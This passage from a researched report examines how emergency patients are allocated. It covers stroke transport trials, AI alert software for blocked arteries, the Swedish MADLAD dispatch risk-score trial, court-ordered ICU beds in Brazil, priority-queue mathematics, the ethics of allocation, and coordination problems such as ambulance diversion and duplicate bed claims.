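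Two other findings suggest that the answer depends on the patient and the place. *Workflow Times and Outcomes in Patients Triaged for a Suspected Severe Stroke* (2022) reported that, in RACECAT, patients whom crews reached more than two hours after the stroke began did better with direct transport. On the Hawaiian island of Oahu, patients reached the specialist centre 66 minutes sooner after crews began bypassing other hospitals, according to *Reducing onset-to-door times* (Sun, Chun and colleagues, 2026). This was a before-and-after study, and one would expect patients to reach the specialist centre sooner when crews skip the stop on the way.

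The 2026 American guideline bases the choice of hospital on the local system. According to *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician*, by Zachrison, Adeoye and Scott, if transfers to a distant specialist centre are fast, there is no benefit in bypassing a hospital that is good at giving the drug in order to reach that centre. Elsewhere, crews should consider going directly to the specialist centre.

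Software could apply this rule if it had each local hospital's usual time from arrival to drug treatment and from arrival to onward transfer. Few bed maps are likely to include these figures. None of these trials tested software that chose the destination, so they can inform the design of an allocation system but do not show that one would work.

### Alerts that find the specialist

After the first scan, several software products also look for a blocked artery in the images and send an alert to the stroke team's phones, so specialists can start preparing before a radiologist has read the scan.

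*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested one of these products, Viz.AI, at four hospitals in the Houston area. The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital gets the software but at different times, which helps separate the software's effect from gradual improvements in care. The researchers chose the order at random, except that the main teaching hospital went last.

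The analysis covered 243 patients who had thrombectomy. With the alerts, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from about 100 minutes. Disability after 90 days did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but the researchers could not clearly explain this, and 11 minutes seems too little to account for it. The software also included a group messaging app, so better communication may have saved some of the time.

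All four hospitals could perform thrombectomy, and the trial excluded patients transferred from elsewhere. It therefore tested whether alerts speed up treatment for patients already at a suitable hospital. It did not test whether alerts get patients transferred to one sooner, which is the more relevant question for the woman at the small local hospital.

*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) compared 129 patients transferred before the software was introduced with 136 transferred afterwards, at two local hospitals that refer patients to a specialist centre in Barcelona. The median time from arrival to the transfer request was 59 minutes before and 61 minutes after, with no significant difference after adjustment. A remote neurologist made each decision in both periods, and the hospitals could already share images quickly, so the software may have had little delay left to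 remove.

The time from arrival at the local hospital to thrombectomy was about 31 minutes shorter. The researchers attributed this mainly to local hospitals doing more scans of the brain's arteries, which reduced repeat scans at the specialist centre.

The software's predictions from a plain brain scan would also have been a poor basis for refusing transfers. Of the 61 patients with a prediction who went on to have thrombectomy, the software had rated 20 as having a low probability of a large blockage. An automatic rule that transferred only high-probability patients would not have transferred those 20, about a third of the group.

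The results from England are much more positive. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that at 26 hospitals using similar software, the share of stroke patients receiving thrombectomy doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%. At hospitals that had to transfer patients for the procedure, the software was associated with 64 minutes less between patients' arrival and departure. By 2025, every stroke centre in England had such software.

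These figures probably overstate the software's effect. Thrombectomy rates also rose at the other English hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%, and Olive-Gadea and colleagues point out that many of those hospitals had access to AI too. Doctors at the 26 hospitals used the software for only some patients. If they used it mostly when they already suspected a large blockage, those patients would have been more likely to get a fast transfer even without it. This is the same problem as in CONNECT-AI, except that doctors made the choice instead of ambulance crews.

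### SAVE-R and the 2026 prototypes

SAVE-R, the most prominent of Korea's newer systems, is a platform in Daegu that sends requests to six hospitals at once. The factors it considers come close to the definition of suitability above, because they include the treatment the patient will ultimately need and whether a specialised team is available. The only evidence so far comes from a staged demonstration, which showed that the speech recognition, heart-tracing analysis and hospital requests could work together. It could not show whether real patients would reach better hospitals.

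Asia Business Daily reported that the AI platforms at the demonstration had a "concordance rate" of over 90% for diagnosis and around 90% for treatment. It cited no study and did not say how many patients the rates covered or whose judgement the software was compared with. Like the accuracy figure in the RegulaRN study, such a rate could also hide the most important errors. At the same event, the health minister pointed to fewer deaths in an earlier regional pilot, but that pilot tested new transfer rules, not SAVE-R.

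The platform may also work less well in rural areas. Gyeongbuk, the province around Daegu, includes mountains and the island of Ulleungdo, and its transfer plan relies on helicopters. The published list of factors includes distance, but not whether a helicopter is available or the weather allows it to fly.

Yonsei University's Severance Hospital has developed another prototype with the National Fire Agency. The cardiologist Hyuk-Jae Chang, who leads the project, was also the corresponding author of the CONNECT-AI paper. According to CDO Magazine's *South Korea’s Severance Hospital Unveils AI-Powered Ambulance Platform* (2026), the prototype combines ten AI models that write up the crew's conversations, predict deterioration, score severity from the ambulance's camera footage and recommend hospitals.

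The only results so far are from a user survey. Asia Business Daily's *Severance Hospital Develops AI Emergency Activity Support Platform* reports an overall satisfaction score of 86, against a target of 80, with particular praise for the hospital recommendations. The team plans to measure response times, paperwork and accuracy in the next phase. Satisfaction matters because crews will not use a system they dislike, but it is weak evidence that patients benefit. The 114 crew members surveyed in the CONNECT-AI study also liked the hospital recommendations best, yet long transports increased.

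CONNECT-AI suggests two possible problems for SAVE-R's planned ambulance trial. SAVE-R runs on the tablets crews already carry, which should remove one reason for not using it, but a busy emergency doctor still has to click "accept", and too few did so in 2021. The trial should also compare all patients in ambulances that have the software with all patients in similar ambulances without it. If it counts only patients for whom crews chose to use SAVE-R, a lower death rate will be as hard to interpret as the 0.64% in CONNECT-AI.

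## Priority: who goes first when resources run short

Most allocation systems that order a queue serve the patient with the most urgent score first. The argument for this rule has three premises:

1. The score ranks patients correctly by need, meaning how much harm a delay would do them.
2. The patients it ranks highest gain the most from faster treatment.
3. The patients it passes over can safely wait.

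A wrong ranking delays care for the patients the priority rule is supposed to protect. If the top-ranked patients gain little from faster treatment, making the others wait achieves little. If waiting is dangerous, the rule shifts harm from one patient to another, which may still be worthwhile but needs a different justification.

### The MADLAD trial

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether a risk score helps dispatchers rank patients. The trial, MADLAD, ran from February 2021 to December 2024 at dispatch centres in two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, though the second centre joined only for the last six months. The regions have about 499,000 people and at most 32 ambulances on duty.

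The trial covered moments when at least two patients were waiting and one ambulance came free. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already rated as needing an ambulance without lights and sirens. The centres usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls, so shortages mostly affect these lower-priority patients.

The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. The server assigned each comparison at random to one of two groups. In the intervention group, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was not. In the control group, the software calculated the scores but hid them. In both groups, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then chose a patient.

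The model combined many small decision trees and used 2,367 inputs, mostly words and phrases from the call notes and answers to the nurses' questions. It estimated the chance of four outcomes: an abnormal finding when the crew first examined the patient, a journey to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. The risk score weighted these 4:2:1:1.

The primary outcome was whether the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which crews calculate from vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Ties counted as correct, so a random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time.

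| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons analysed | 585 | 660 |
| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Ambulance went to the patient the model ranked highest | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Average NEWS gap between the chosen patient and the others | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

Showing dispatchers the score led to about one extra correct choice in every 17. This gain is small, but the score raised their accuracy from only 6.8 percentage points above chance to 12.6. They also decided faster with the score, although the researchers had not planned to measure speed.

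Dispatchers followed the score about four times in five. If they had always followed it, the ambulance would have gone to the patient with the highest NEWS 72.2% of the time, according to an analysis the researchers added later. The coloured marker did not help dispatchers decide when to trust the model. The model was right 78.5% of the time when it was confident and 67.4% when it was not, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often.

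The main result is fragile, with an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). The researchers estimated some missing vital signs and found that changing the random seed for this step could change whether the result was statistically significant. They had planned to include 1,500 comparisons but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may also have repeated a comparison when the software hid the score, which would explain why the control group was smaller.

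More fundamentally, these outcomes all describe who went first, and none measures whether patients came to less harm as a result. NEWS also measures severity more than need, so it could rank a stroke patient too low. The trial left out the most urgent patients, for whom a wrong choice does the most harm.

Dispatch centres that use fixed protocols or human judgement also make errors, some of them systematic. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* found that 85% of severely injured patients got high priority, and that older people and women were more likely to be wrongly given low priority. MADLAD showed no sign of the same bias, since the patient's age and sex did not help predict NEWS after accounting for the risk score.

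A fixed protocol can also miss a danger if it omits a relevant question. Browne Jacobson, a law firm, describes two men with head injuries whose calls were given a target response time of two hours. One waited nearly eight hours, and both died soon after reaching hospital. According to the coroners' reports, the dispatch algorithm did not take into account whether a patient with a bleeding head injury was taking blood thinners.

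### What dispatchers weigh that a score leaves out

Dispatchers in the MADLAD trial had to exclude any comparison of patients in which something other than clinical risk should decide priority, such as the distance to a patient, a patient lying outdoors in the cold, or healthcare staff already at the scene. The trial therefore tested the score only where these factors did not matter.

They matter a great deal in ordinary work. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, interviewed 13 Swedish dispatchers about what they do when ambulances run short. The dispatchers described several considerations:

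- **Coverage.** Sending the last ambulance in an area leaves nobody to answer the next call there. Dispatchers sometimes let lower-priority patients wait past their target time to avoid this.
- **Distance.** An ambulance 30 minutes away may reach the patient later than a nearer one that is about to become free.
- **Deterioration.** Patients get worse while they wait, so dispatchers go back through the queue with nurses and change priorities.
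- **Other help.** A fire crew or helicopter may be able to go instead.

A risk score covers only people who have already called. Suppose a rural district has one ambulance left and the only patient waiting has a broken wrist. That patient is first in the queue, but a dispatcher might reasonably hold the ambulance back in case someone else has a cardiac arrest.

The dispatchers liked automatic dispatch for its speed, but one warned against using it for calls about psychiatric problems, suicide risk or assault, where someone may need to listen first. The dispatchers also described the strain of knowing that a patient might die while they had nothing to send.

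These accounts come from 13 volunteers, and Hill and colleagues did not measure whether the dispatchers' judgements were good. Dispatchers may be good at managing coverage but poor at ranking patients over the phone, as MADLAD's control group suggests. This is a reason to let the score inform the clinical ranking and leave geography to the dispatcher, roughly as MADLAD did.

Hospital staff consider more than severity when deciding whom to treat first. *Patient Priority*, a study of emergency departments, found that when patients waiting for a ward bed were blocking the department, staff began to favour patients who could go home after treatment. This keeps patients moving through the department, but it can put a less ill patient ahead of a sicker one.

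### Intensive care beds by court order

A Brazilian study offers some evidence on whether the highest-ranked patients gain the most. In the Federal District, around the capital Brasília, a doctor assigns each patient who needs an intensive care bed a priority level from I to IV. Some patients go to court over long waits, and a judge can move them ahead of patients with higher priority.

Dos Santos, de Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritization of ICU beds with renal replacement therapy support by court order*, followed 883 adults who went to court in 2017 and 2018 for an intensive care bed with dialysis, and found that 407 never got one.

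| Priority level | Died, with a bed | Died, without a bed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: critically ill and likely to benefit | 53.2% of 154 | 98.0% of 101 | 45 points |
| II: at risk of rapid decline | 45.0% of 109 | 75.4% of 69 | 30 points |
| III: critically ill, with a reduced chance of survival | 69.3% of 199 | 88.2% of 195 | 19 points |
| IV: dying, or too well to need intensive care | 42.9% of 14 | 33.3% of 42 | −10 points |
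| All | 57.8% of 476 | 82.8% of 407 | 25 points |

(The article's text gives the overall death rates as 55.1% and 25.8%, but these are the shares of the dead and of the survivors who had no bed.)

Patients ranked higher seem to benefit more from a bed. If the figures are taken at face value, moving 100 beds from level III patients to level I patients would save about 26 more lives. The difference between levels II and III is less clear, because after the researchers matched similar patients, a bed reduced the odds of death by about the same proportion at both levels.

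The figures probably exaggerate the benefit of a bed, because the longer patients survived, the more time they had to get one. A patient who died two hours after the request counts as having had no bed. This bias is likely to be largest at level I, where patients die fastest. The researchers also had no SOFA scores, so the patients who got beds may have been less ill than others at the same level.

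Of the patients in the study who went to court, courts and hospitals gave beds to 213 at the lower-priority levels III and IV. Another 170 at the higher-priority levels I and II got none, and 151 of them died. Some of those who died might have lived if they had got the beds given to lower-priority patients, but the study does not show which beds were free at the same time. It also leaves out everyone who did not sue, including patients who lost their turn to someone with a court order.

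Rebeca Molina's family, who said that other patients had overtaken her, also went to court. Guidance for judges in Minas Gerais, CIJMG's *Internações em leitos de Unidade de Terapia Intensiva (UTI)* (2023), recommends that a judge first ask the coordination centre, if there is time, where the patient is in the queue and whether an order would harm someone in greater need. It recommends enforcing an order preferably by seizing public money to pay for a private bed, so that nobody in the public queue has to wait longer. This may often be feasible, since Brazil had 4.9 private intensive care beds per 10,000 people with private cover in 2020, compared with 1.4 public beds per 10,000. However, it requires a private hospital with room for the patient.

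### A queue with two classes

Whether low-priority patients can safely wait depends on how long they wait. Suppose an emergency department has one resuscitation bed. Patients stay for four hours on average, and 0.225 patients arrive per hour, so the bed is in use 90% of the time. Half the patients are high priority and half are low priority.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* gives the standard formula for the mean wait of class p, where class 1 goes first:

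Wₚ = W₀ / ((1 − σₚ₋₁)(1 − σₚ))

Here σₚ is the share of the time that the bed is in use by class p and all the classes above it, and σ₀ is zero. W₀ is half the sum, over all classes, of the arrival rate times the average squared length of stay. It equals the average time a new arrival waits for the current occupant to leave, counting zero if the bed is empty. In this example it is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 hours. The mean waits are:

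- **First come, first served:** 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 hours for everyone
- **High class:** 3.6 / 0.55 = 6.5 hours
- **Low class:** 3.6 / (0.55 × 0.1) = 65 hours

*The M/G/1 priority system*, a set of lecture notes, derives the formula. A low-priority patient has an average of 36 hours of treatment ahead of them on arrival. During each hour they wait, new high-priority patients arrive who need 0.45 hours of treatment on average, and all of them go first. The average wait is therefore 36 / (1 − 0.45), or about 65 hours, and about seven later arrivals overtake the patient.

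The average over both classes is still 36 hours. Changing the order cannot reduce this average as long as both classes have the same average length of stay, so shortening the wait for one class lengthens it for the other.

The formula assumes that patients arrive at random, nobody interrupts a treatment, and the queue has settled into a steady pattern. It also assumes that nobody dies, leaves or changes class while waiting, which is unrealistic over 65 hours. The example assumes that lengths of stay vary widely, following an exponential distribution. If every stay lasted four hours, all the waits would halve. A hospital with many beds would also have much shorter waits, so the ratio between the classes' waits is more informative than their length in hours.

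That ratio is the price of misclassification. A high-class patient whom the score puts in the low class waits ten times as long. With two classes, the ratio is 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the bed is in use, so the same mistake costs more when the department is busier:

| Bed in use | First come, first served | High class | Low class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 hours | 4.3 hours | 14 hours | 3.3 |
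| 80% | 16 hours | 5.3 hours | 27 hours | 5 |
| 90% | 36 hours | 6.5 hours | 65 hours | 10 |
| 95% | 76 hours | 7.2 hours | 145 hours | 20 |

Suppose the score puts 15% of urgent patients in the low class, the error rate in the Norwegian study, and enough non-urgent patients in the high class to keep the two classes equal in size. At 90% use, urgent patients wait 15 hours on average instead of 6.5. The misclassified 15% account for nearly two-thirds of the total wait among urgent patients.

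Over-triage does not solve the problem, because it lengthens the wait for both classes. If cautious staff classify more patients as high-priority, raising that class's share of the bed's time from 45% to 70%, the high-priority wait rises from 6.5 to 12 hours and the low-priority wait from 65 to 120 hours. If high-priority patients alone could keep the bed full, low-priority patients would eventually stop getting it.

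Ambulance allocation is worse in one respect, because a dispatcher can redirect an ambulance already on its way. *Coroner expresses ‘deep concerns’ after man dies waiting for ambulance* (Neal, 2025) describes a man in Auckland, New Zealand, who lay dying after a fall. Dispatchers sent two ambulances and diverted each to a higher-priority job. An ambulance arrived after 45 minutes and five emergency calls.

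Studies of whole systems are more reassuring. In Finland, *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* found little under-triage among calls that dispatchers had rated as non-urgent. *Emergency department crowding during a 360-day period* found no clear link between crowding and deaths within 24 hours at a large hospital, and suggested that triage may have protected the sickest patients. But it did not count later deaths and had no data on how ill individual patients were.

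Low priority is probably safe for most patients but dangerous for a few who are hard to identify. For example, in *Characteristics and mortality of patients categorised with non-specific symptoms*, 6.94% of callers with vague symptoms died within 30 days, a higher rate than among other callers, though their age and other illnesses may partly explain this.

### Limits on overtaking

One remedy is to raise patients' priority as they wait. In *Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022), for example, a patient's priority can be their waiting time multiplied by a fixed rate for their class. If patients in the high-priority class gain three points an hour and those in the low-priority class gain one, a low-priority patient who has waited nine hours goes ahead of any high-priority patient who has waited less than three.

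In the example with the bed in use 90% of the time, this rule would cut the wait for low-priority patients from 65 hours to 51 but raise the wait for high-priority patients from 6.5 hours to 21. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (Bilodeau and Stanford, 2020) analyses a gentler version, in which low-priority patients start to gain credit only after a fixed delay. This mainly helps the patients who have waited longest.

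Giving patients credit for waiting works badly in a severe shortage. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) shows that as demand approaches capacity, every class's wait grows without limit under this rule, while strict priority limits that growth to the lowest class. At 95% of capacity, high-priority patients would wait about 41 hours under the three-to-one rule, compared with 7 under strict priority. Oz and colleagues suggest keeping the lowest class strictly last during a surge and letting the other classes earn credit among themselves. This protects urgent patients but gives the lowest class no credit for waiting when it already waits longest, so it is defensible only if those patients can safely wait.

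Many hospital staff already give patients informal credit for time spent waiting. Ding, Park and colleagues studied more than 186,000 visits to four emergency departments in the Vancouver area for *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*. When staff chose between waiting patients at triage levels 2 and 3, they took the less urgent level 3 patient 57% of the time, often because that patient had waited longer.

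A second remedy is a maximum wait, after which the patient moves to the front or a doctor has to decide. It guarantees an end to overtaking only if there is enough capacity. With a 12-hour limit in the example, most low-priority patients would reach the limit, and the queue would work much like first come, first served. Targets can also backfire. In Vancouver, patients gained priority as they waited, but this mostly stopped at about the target time for their level. Patients who had already waited past the target could therefore wait much longer without moving up.

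Forced reassessment is the most direct remedy for a wrong or outdated score. At set intervals, a nurse phones or examines each waiting patient and changes their priority class if necessary. Patients move up because they are sicker, so reassessment does not weaken urgent patients' priority the way credit for waiting does. But it takes staff time. In the example, about seven low-priority patients are waiting at any moment, so a five-minute check of each patient every hour would take about 37 minutes of a nurse's time per hour for a single bed.

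Coroners' cases show how reassessment can fail:

- **The review comes too late.** Philip Ross, in Surrey, England, fell and could not move. His call had a two-hour target, but paramedics took about three hours, while his wife made increasingly anxious calls. According to Epsom and Ewell Times, the coroner was concerned that the ambulance service had not shown that it was meeting its timeline for clinicians to review such calls.
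- **The review becomes another queue.** West Midlands Ambulance Service began sending most lower-priority calls to clinicians before deciding whether to send an ambulance. Patient Safety Learning's *New triage policy implicated in 44 year old’s death* reports that a patient with type 1 diabetes died after a long delay in that decision. The service says it has since sped up the reviews.
- **The patient is not on the list.** In New Zealand, Johnathon Taituma called because he was having trouble breathing, and the call-taker gave him the wrong priority code. According to Newstalk ZB, he got neither an ambulance nor a place in the queue. The coroner found that he might otherwise have survived.

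Reassessment therefore needs its own deadline, an alarm when staff miss it, and a check that every open call is in a queue. A second call from a relative should also trigger a review.

### Need, lives saved or a lottery

Even a perfect score does not determine which patients should go first. Three of the main answers are to favour those in greatest need, save the most lives, or draw lots.

**Need.** The case for treating the sickest first is that people who are worst off have the strongest claim to help. Waiting could kill a patient who is critically ill, whereas a patient with a broken wrist would lose a few hours. This argument is most convincing when everyone will be treated eventually, as in most ambulance queues. It is weaker when some patients will never get a bed, because the sickest may die even with treatment.

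**Lives saved.** Every life counts equally, so it is better to save more of them. People who do not yet know whether they will fall ill, or how badly, would have reason to choose this rule because it gives them the best chance of surviving. In the earlier example, giving 100 intensive care beds to patients like Bruno, who would benefit most, would save 40 lives, while giving them to patients like Carla, who was the sickest, would save five. The main objection is that the rule may penalise people who are already disadvantaged, because disability, poverty and poor past care can reduce how much a patient benefits from treatment. The rule also relies on estimates of benefit that nobody can make well.

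**A lottery** gives everyone the same chance and treats nobody's life as worth less. Doctors, politicians and biased scores cannot influence a fair draw. With 100 beds for 300 patients, 100 each like Ana, Bruno and Carla, a lottery would save about 16 lives on average, far fewer than 40 but more than the sickest-first rule would save here. However, it gives Ana, who hardly needs the bed, the same chance as Bruno. It is also awkward in practice, because a draw needs a group and emergency patients arrive one at a time.

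A lottery is more attractive as a tie-breaker. If a score cannot reliably distinguish a patient at 6.8 from one at 6.9, ranking one above the other is arbitrary too, though it looks like a medical judgement. A system could group such patients into one band and draw lots among them. The Federal District ranks patients by severity and likely benefit, then breaks ties by the time of the request. This is simpler and limits how often later requests overtake earlier ones at the same priority level, but it favours patients who reached a hospital quickly or whose doctor filled in the form first.

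## Coordination: conflicts between assignments made at once

Two assignments can each be the best choice for one patient and still give a bad result together. Suppose an ambulance crew pick up a man with a broken hip. The nearest hospital is 10 minutes away and has one place left, so they take him there. A few minutes later, another crew pick up a woman having a stroke. The same hospital is 12 minutes away and could have treated her, but it is now full. Her crew take her to a second hospital, which cannot treat her stroke and transfers her to a third. She reaches treatment after 90 minutes.

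The second hospital could have treated the broken hip, and it was 15 minutes from the man:

| | Man with the broken hip | Woman with the stroke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient in turn | 10 min | 90 min | 100 min |
| Destinations swapped | 15 min | 12 min | 27 min |

The swap adds five minutes for the man and saves the woman 78. Neither crew made a mistake, and an investigator who reviewed either journey alone would find nothing wrong with it.

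### The assignment problem

Mathematicians call this an assignment problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of sending patient i to hospital j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the patient goes there and 0 if not. Hospital j has Kⱼ places. The task is to

- minimise the total cost, Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ
- so that every patient goes to exactly one hospital: Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each i
- and no hospital gets more patients than it has places: Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Kⱼ for each j.

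Assigning a patient to a hospital that cannot treat them carries a very high penalty. In a more general version of the problem, patients use different amounts of a resource, such as nursing hours. That version is harder, but a computer can still solve it for the number of emergency patients a region has at any moment.

Choosing what the optimiser should minimise is harder than the calculation. If it minimises total minutes of delay, it treats a minute's delay for a broken hip as equal to a minute's delay for a stroke. Had the swap delayed the man by 60 minutes and saved the woman 50, the optimiser would have rejected it because the total would have risen, although delay would probably harm the stroke patient far more. The optimiser should therefore minimise expected harm, which depends on the same uncertain estimates of severity and benefit that make it hard to order a queue.

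Timing is the other difficulty, because an optimiser can only swap patients whose crews have already called. If the man's crew call first, the system must either give him the nearest hospital's last place or keep it for a patient who may never come. Sending him to the second hospital delays him by five minutes, but it saves 78 minutes if a stroke patient like this woman needs the place before another one opens. If only minutes count, keeping the place is worthwhile when the chance of that is above about 6%. Swedish dispatchers make a similar judgement when they hold back the last ambulance in an area.

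The system could also wait briefly and assign several patients together. In a region with 12 requests an hour, a two-minute pause gives about a one in three chance that another request arrives to compare with the first. But the pause delays every patient, including the majority who have nobody to swap with. A third option is to redirect ambulances already on the road, which avoids the pause but can leave a hospital team preparing for a patient who never arrives.

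### Crowding around the emptiest hospital

A different conflict can arise when several ambulance crews act on the same information. For example, a bed map shows 2, 3 and 6 free places at three hospitals. Nine crews consult the map before it refreshes, and all nine go to the third hospital because it has the most room. Six patients get a place there and three do not, while five places stay empty at the other two hospitals.

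The map was accurate and there were enough places for everyone. The crews failed because they all used the same information in the same way. If each crew had picked a hospital at random, with probability proportional to the number of places shown there, on average fewer than one patient would have arrived at a full hospital. A reservation system, which subtracts a place from the map as soon as a crew claims it, is better still.

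In practice, distance spreads ambulances across hospitals, since crews in different districts have different nearest hospitals. Software could reduce this spread by giving crews who are close together similar answers from one ranking formula, replacing phone calls shaped by each crew's own habits and contacts.

Repeated over a day, this behaviour can make hospitals swing between crowded and empty. Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, modelled people choosing between two identical queues, using queue lengths that are out of date by a fixed delay. When the delay is short, the queues settle at the same length. Above a critical delay, everyone joins the queue that used to be shorter, it becomes the longer one, and the two swing back and forth indefinitely. The critical delay is

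Δ = 2 arccos(−2μ/λ) / √(λ² − 4μ²)

where λ is the rate at which people arrive at the two queues together and 1/μ is the average time each person stays. With stays of four hours and 2.5 arrivals an hour, the swings begin when the information is about 87 minutes old. With ten arrivals an hour, they begin at about 19 minutes. Busy systems therefore need fresher information than quiet ones. Pender and colleagues give the example of a Florida hospital whose website, at 4:04 p.m., was showing its emergency department's waiting time as of 3:44.

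These thresholds are not forecasts for any real city. The model assumes that everyone is equally far from both queues, that service starts immediately however many people are present, and that a difference of one person makes the shorter queue 2.7 times as popular.

There is some evidence of swings, though it concerns patients who choose a hospital themselves. *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times* (Dong et al., 2019) found that posted waiting times can help spread patients across US hospitals. But its simulations showed that posting waits based on historical averages can cause swings and lengthen the average wait, and it found signs of such swings in real hospital networks.

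The risk of conflict depends largely on how many people respond to the same information. *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements* used data from 1.3 million visits to 17 public emergency departments in Hong Kong and estimated that only 3.1% of patients took account of the posted waits. Those patients would travel an extra 4.8 kilometres to save an hour of waiting. In the study's model, raising the share to 15% and basing the posted figure on the last hour instead of the last three would cut the average wait by 4.6%. The study also warned that old information could do harm if many more people responded. That warning applies to an allocation system that every crew follows, because its response rate would be far above 15%.

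One remedy is to show how fast each queue is changing as well as its length. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) found that this lets queues stay stable with older information, but that giving the rate of change the wrong weight makes them less stable. For ambulances, displaying how many are already on their way to each hospital is simpler and provides much of the benefit.

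### Hospitals that protect themselves

Hospitals also make decisions that affect where patients go. In ambulance diversion, an emergency department that declares itself full asks the ambulance service to take patients elsewhere. In principle this evens out the load. For example, if two departments have one bed each, both in use 80% of the time, and stays average an hour, patients wait four hours on average when each department serves only its own. If every patient can go to whichever bed is free first, the average wait falls to about 1.8 hours. The real gain would be smaller, because walk-in patients cannot be diverted.

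Deo and Gurvich (2011), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Ambulance Diversion*, set out to explain why hospitals often fail to get this benefit. Their model works as follows:

1. Each of two departments chooses a threshold, the number of patients at which it asks for diversion. It wants to minimise the waiting time of its own patients.
2. The ambulance service agrees to divert only if the other department is still open.
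3. If department A sets a low threshold, B gets A's ambulances as well as its own. B can protect itself by setting a lower threshold, and A then has a reason to do the same.
4. The model has an equilibrium in which both thresholds are zero. Both departments are always asking for diversion, so the ambulance service can grant neither request, and every ambulance goes where it would have gone anyway.

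Two emergency departments can reach what Deo and Gurvich call a defensive equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its diversion threshold alone. Patients then wait significantly longer than they would if a single planner controlled the diversions.

The planner's best solution depends on arrival rates and lengths of stay that nobody knows exactly, and it could leave one hospital worse off. Deo and Gurvich therefore propose a simpler rule, under which a department may divert ambulances only when it has no free bed. In the model, this rule comes close to the planner's result and shortens the wait at both hospitals compared with the defensive equilibrium.

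The model has only two departments, which never negotiate, and it measures performance by average waiting time, so delaying a patient with a heart attack counts the same as delaying one with a sprain. It also omits the money hospitals may lose when they turn patients away, which gives them a reason not to divert too early. Kellogg Insight's *When Hospitals Turn Away Ambulances* (2012) reports that individual shift leaders decide whether to divert, with no standard rules.

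Some evidence fits the model. Massachusetts banned ambulance diversion in January 2009, and Gurvich told Kellogg Insight that numerous studies had found no increase in waiting times when hospitals stopped diverting. This could be because hospitals were already in the defensive equilibrium, where diversion achieves nothing, or because diversion had moved too few patients to affect waiting times.

A Korean hospital behaves like a department in the model when it posts a notice of restricted care early because it expects patients whom its neighbours have refused. But the proposed rule would be harder to enforce in Korea, because hospitals there most often cite a lack of staff, and an inspector can count empty beds more easily than available surgeons.

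### Two claims on one place

Duplicate claims can happen even when everyone cooperates. Suppose two coordination centres see at 10:00 that a city has one intensive care bed left. At 10:01 the first centre assigns it to a patient, and at 10:02 the second, whose screen has not updated since 10:00, assigns it to another. Programmers call this a race condition. The usual solution is to make checking and claiming the bed a single step on a single record, so that the second centre's claim fails immediately and its staff can look elsewhere while the patient is still in a safe place.

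This only works if every claim goes through that record, so it fails when a city and a state keep separate lists or a surgeon promises a bed to a colleague by phone. Putting all the regulating doctors in one place, as Minas Gerais did, removes some of these divisions, but two doctors there can still claim the same bed if the software allows both claims.

Sending requests to several hospitals at once creates the opposite problem, in which one patient has several places. If two hospitals accept within seconds of each other, both may call in a team. Somebody also has to choose between them. Taking the first to accept is fast, but the hospital that responds fastest may not be the best one for the patient. The software could instead wait perhaps 30 seconds after the first acceptance and then pick the most suitable hospital that has accepted.

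Hospitals may overbook when each patient's request goes to several hospitals at once. Suppose a hospital with one free catheter team is asked to take three heart attack patients, and five other hospitals are also asked to take each patient. Its doctors expect to receive about one in six of the patients they accept, so they accept all three. If they are right, the chance that two or more arrive is only 7%. On a night when most of the other hospitals refuse, each patient might have a one in two chance of coming, and the risk rises to 50%. Overbooking is therefore most dangerous when places are scarcest. A system can prevent it by withdrawing its other requests to a hospital as soon as one patient is confirmed there.

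### South Korea's 2026 pilots

South Korea has tried to solve these conflicts mainly by deciding who chooses. The pilot in Gwangju and the two Jeolla provinces, from March to May 2026, divided the decision according to the patient's condition, as Asia Business Daily explained:

| Patient | Who chooses the hospital |
|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest or similar | The guidelines name the hospital in advance |
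| Severe (Pre-KTAS levels 1 and 2) | The regional situation room, after checking which hospitals can accept |
| Moderate or mild (levels 3 to 5) | The ambulance crew, under agreed guidelines |

If the search for a hospital to take a severe patient stalls, the situation room can name a "priority receiving hospital" that must take the patient and provide at least stabilising treatment. Having one room choose hospitals for all the severe patients in a region should prevent many of the conflicts described above, because its staff can see who else is waiting.

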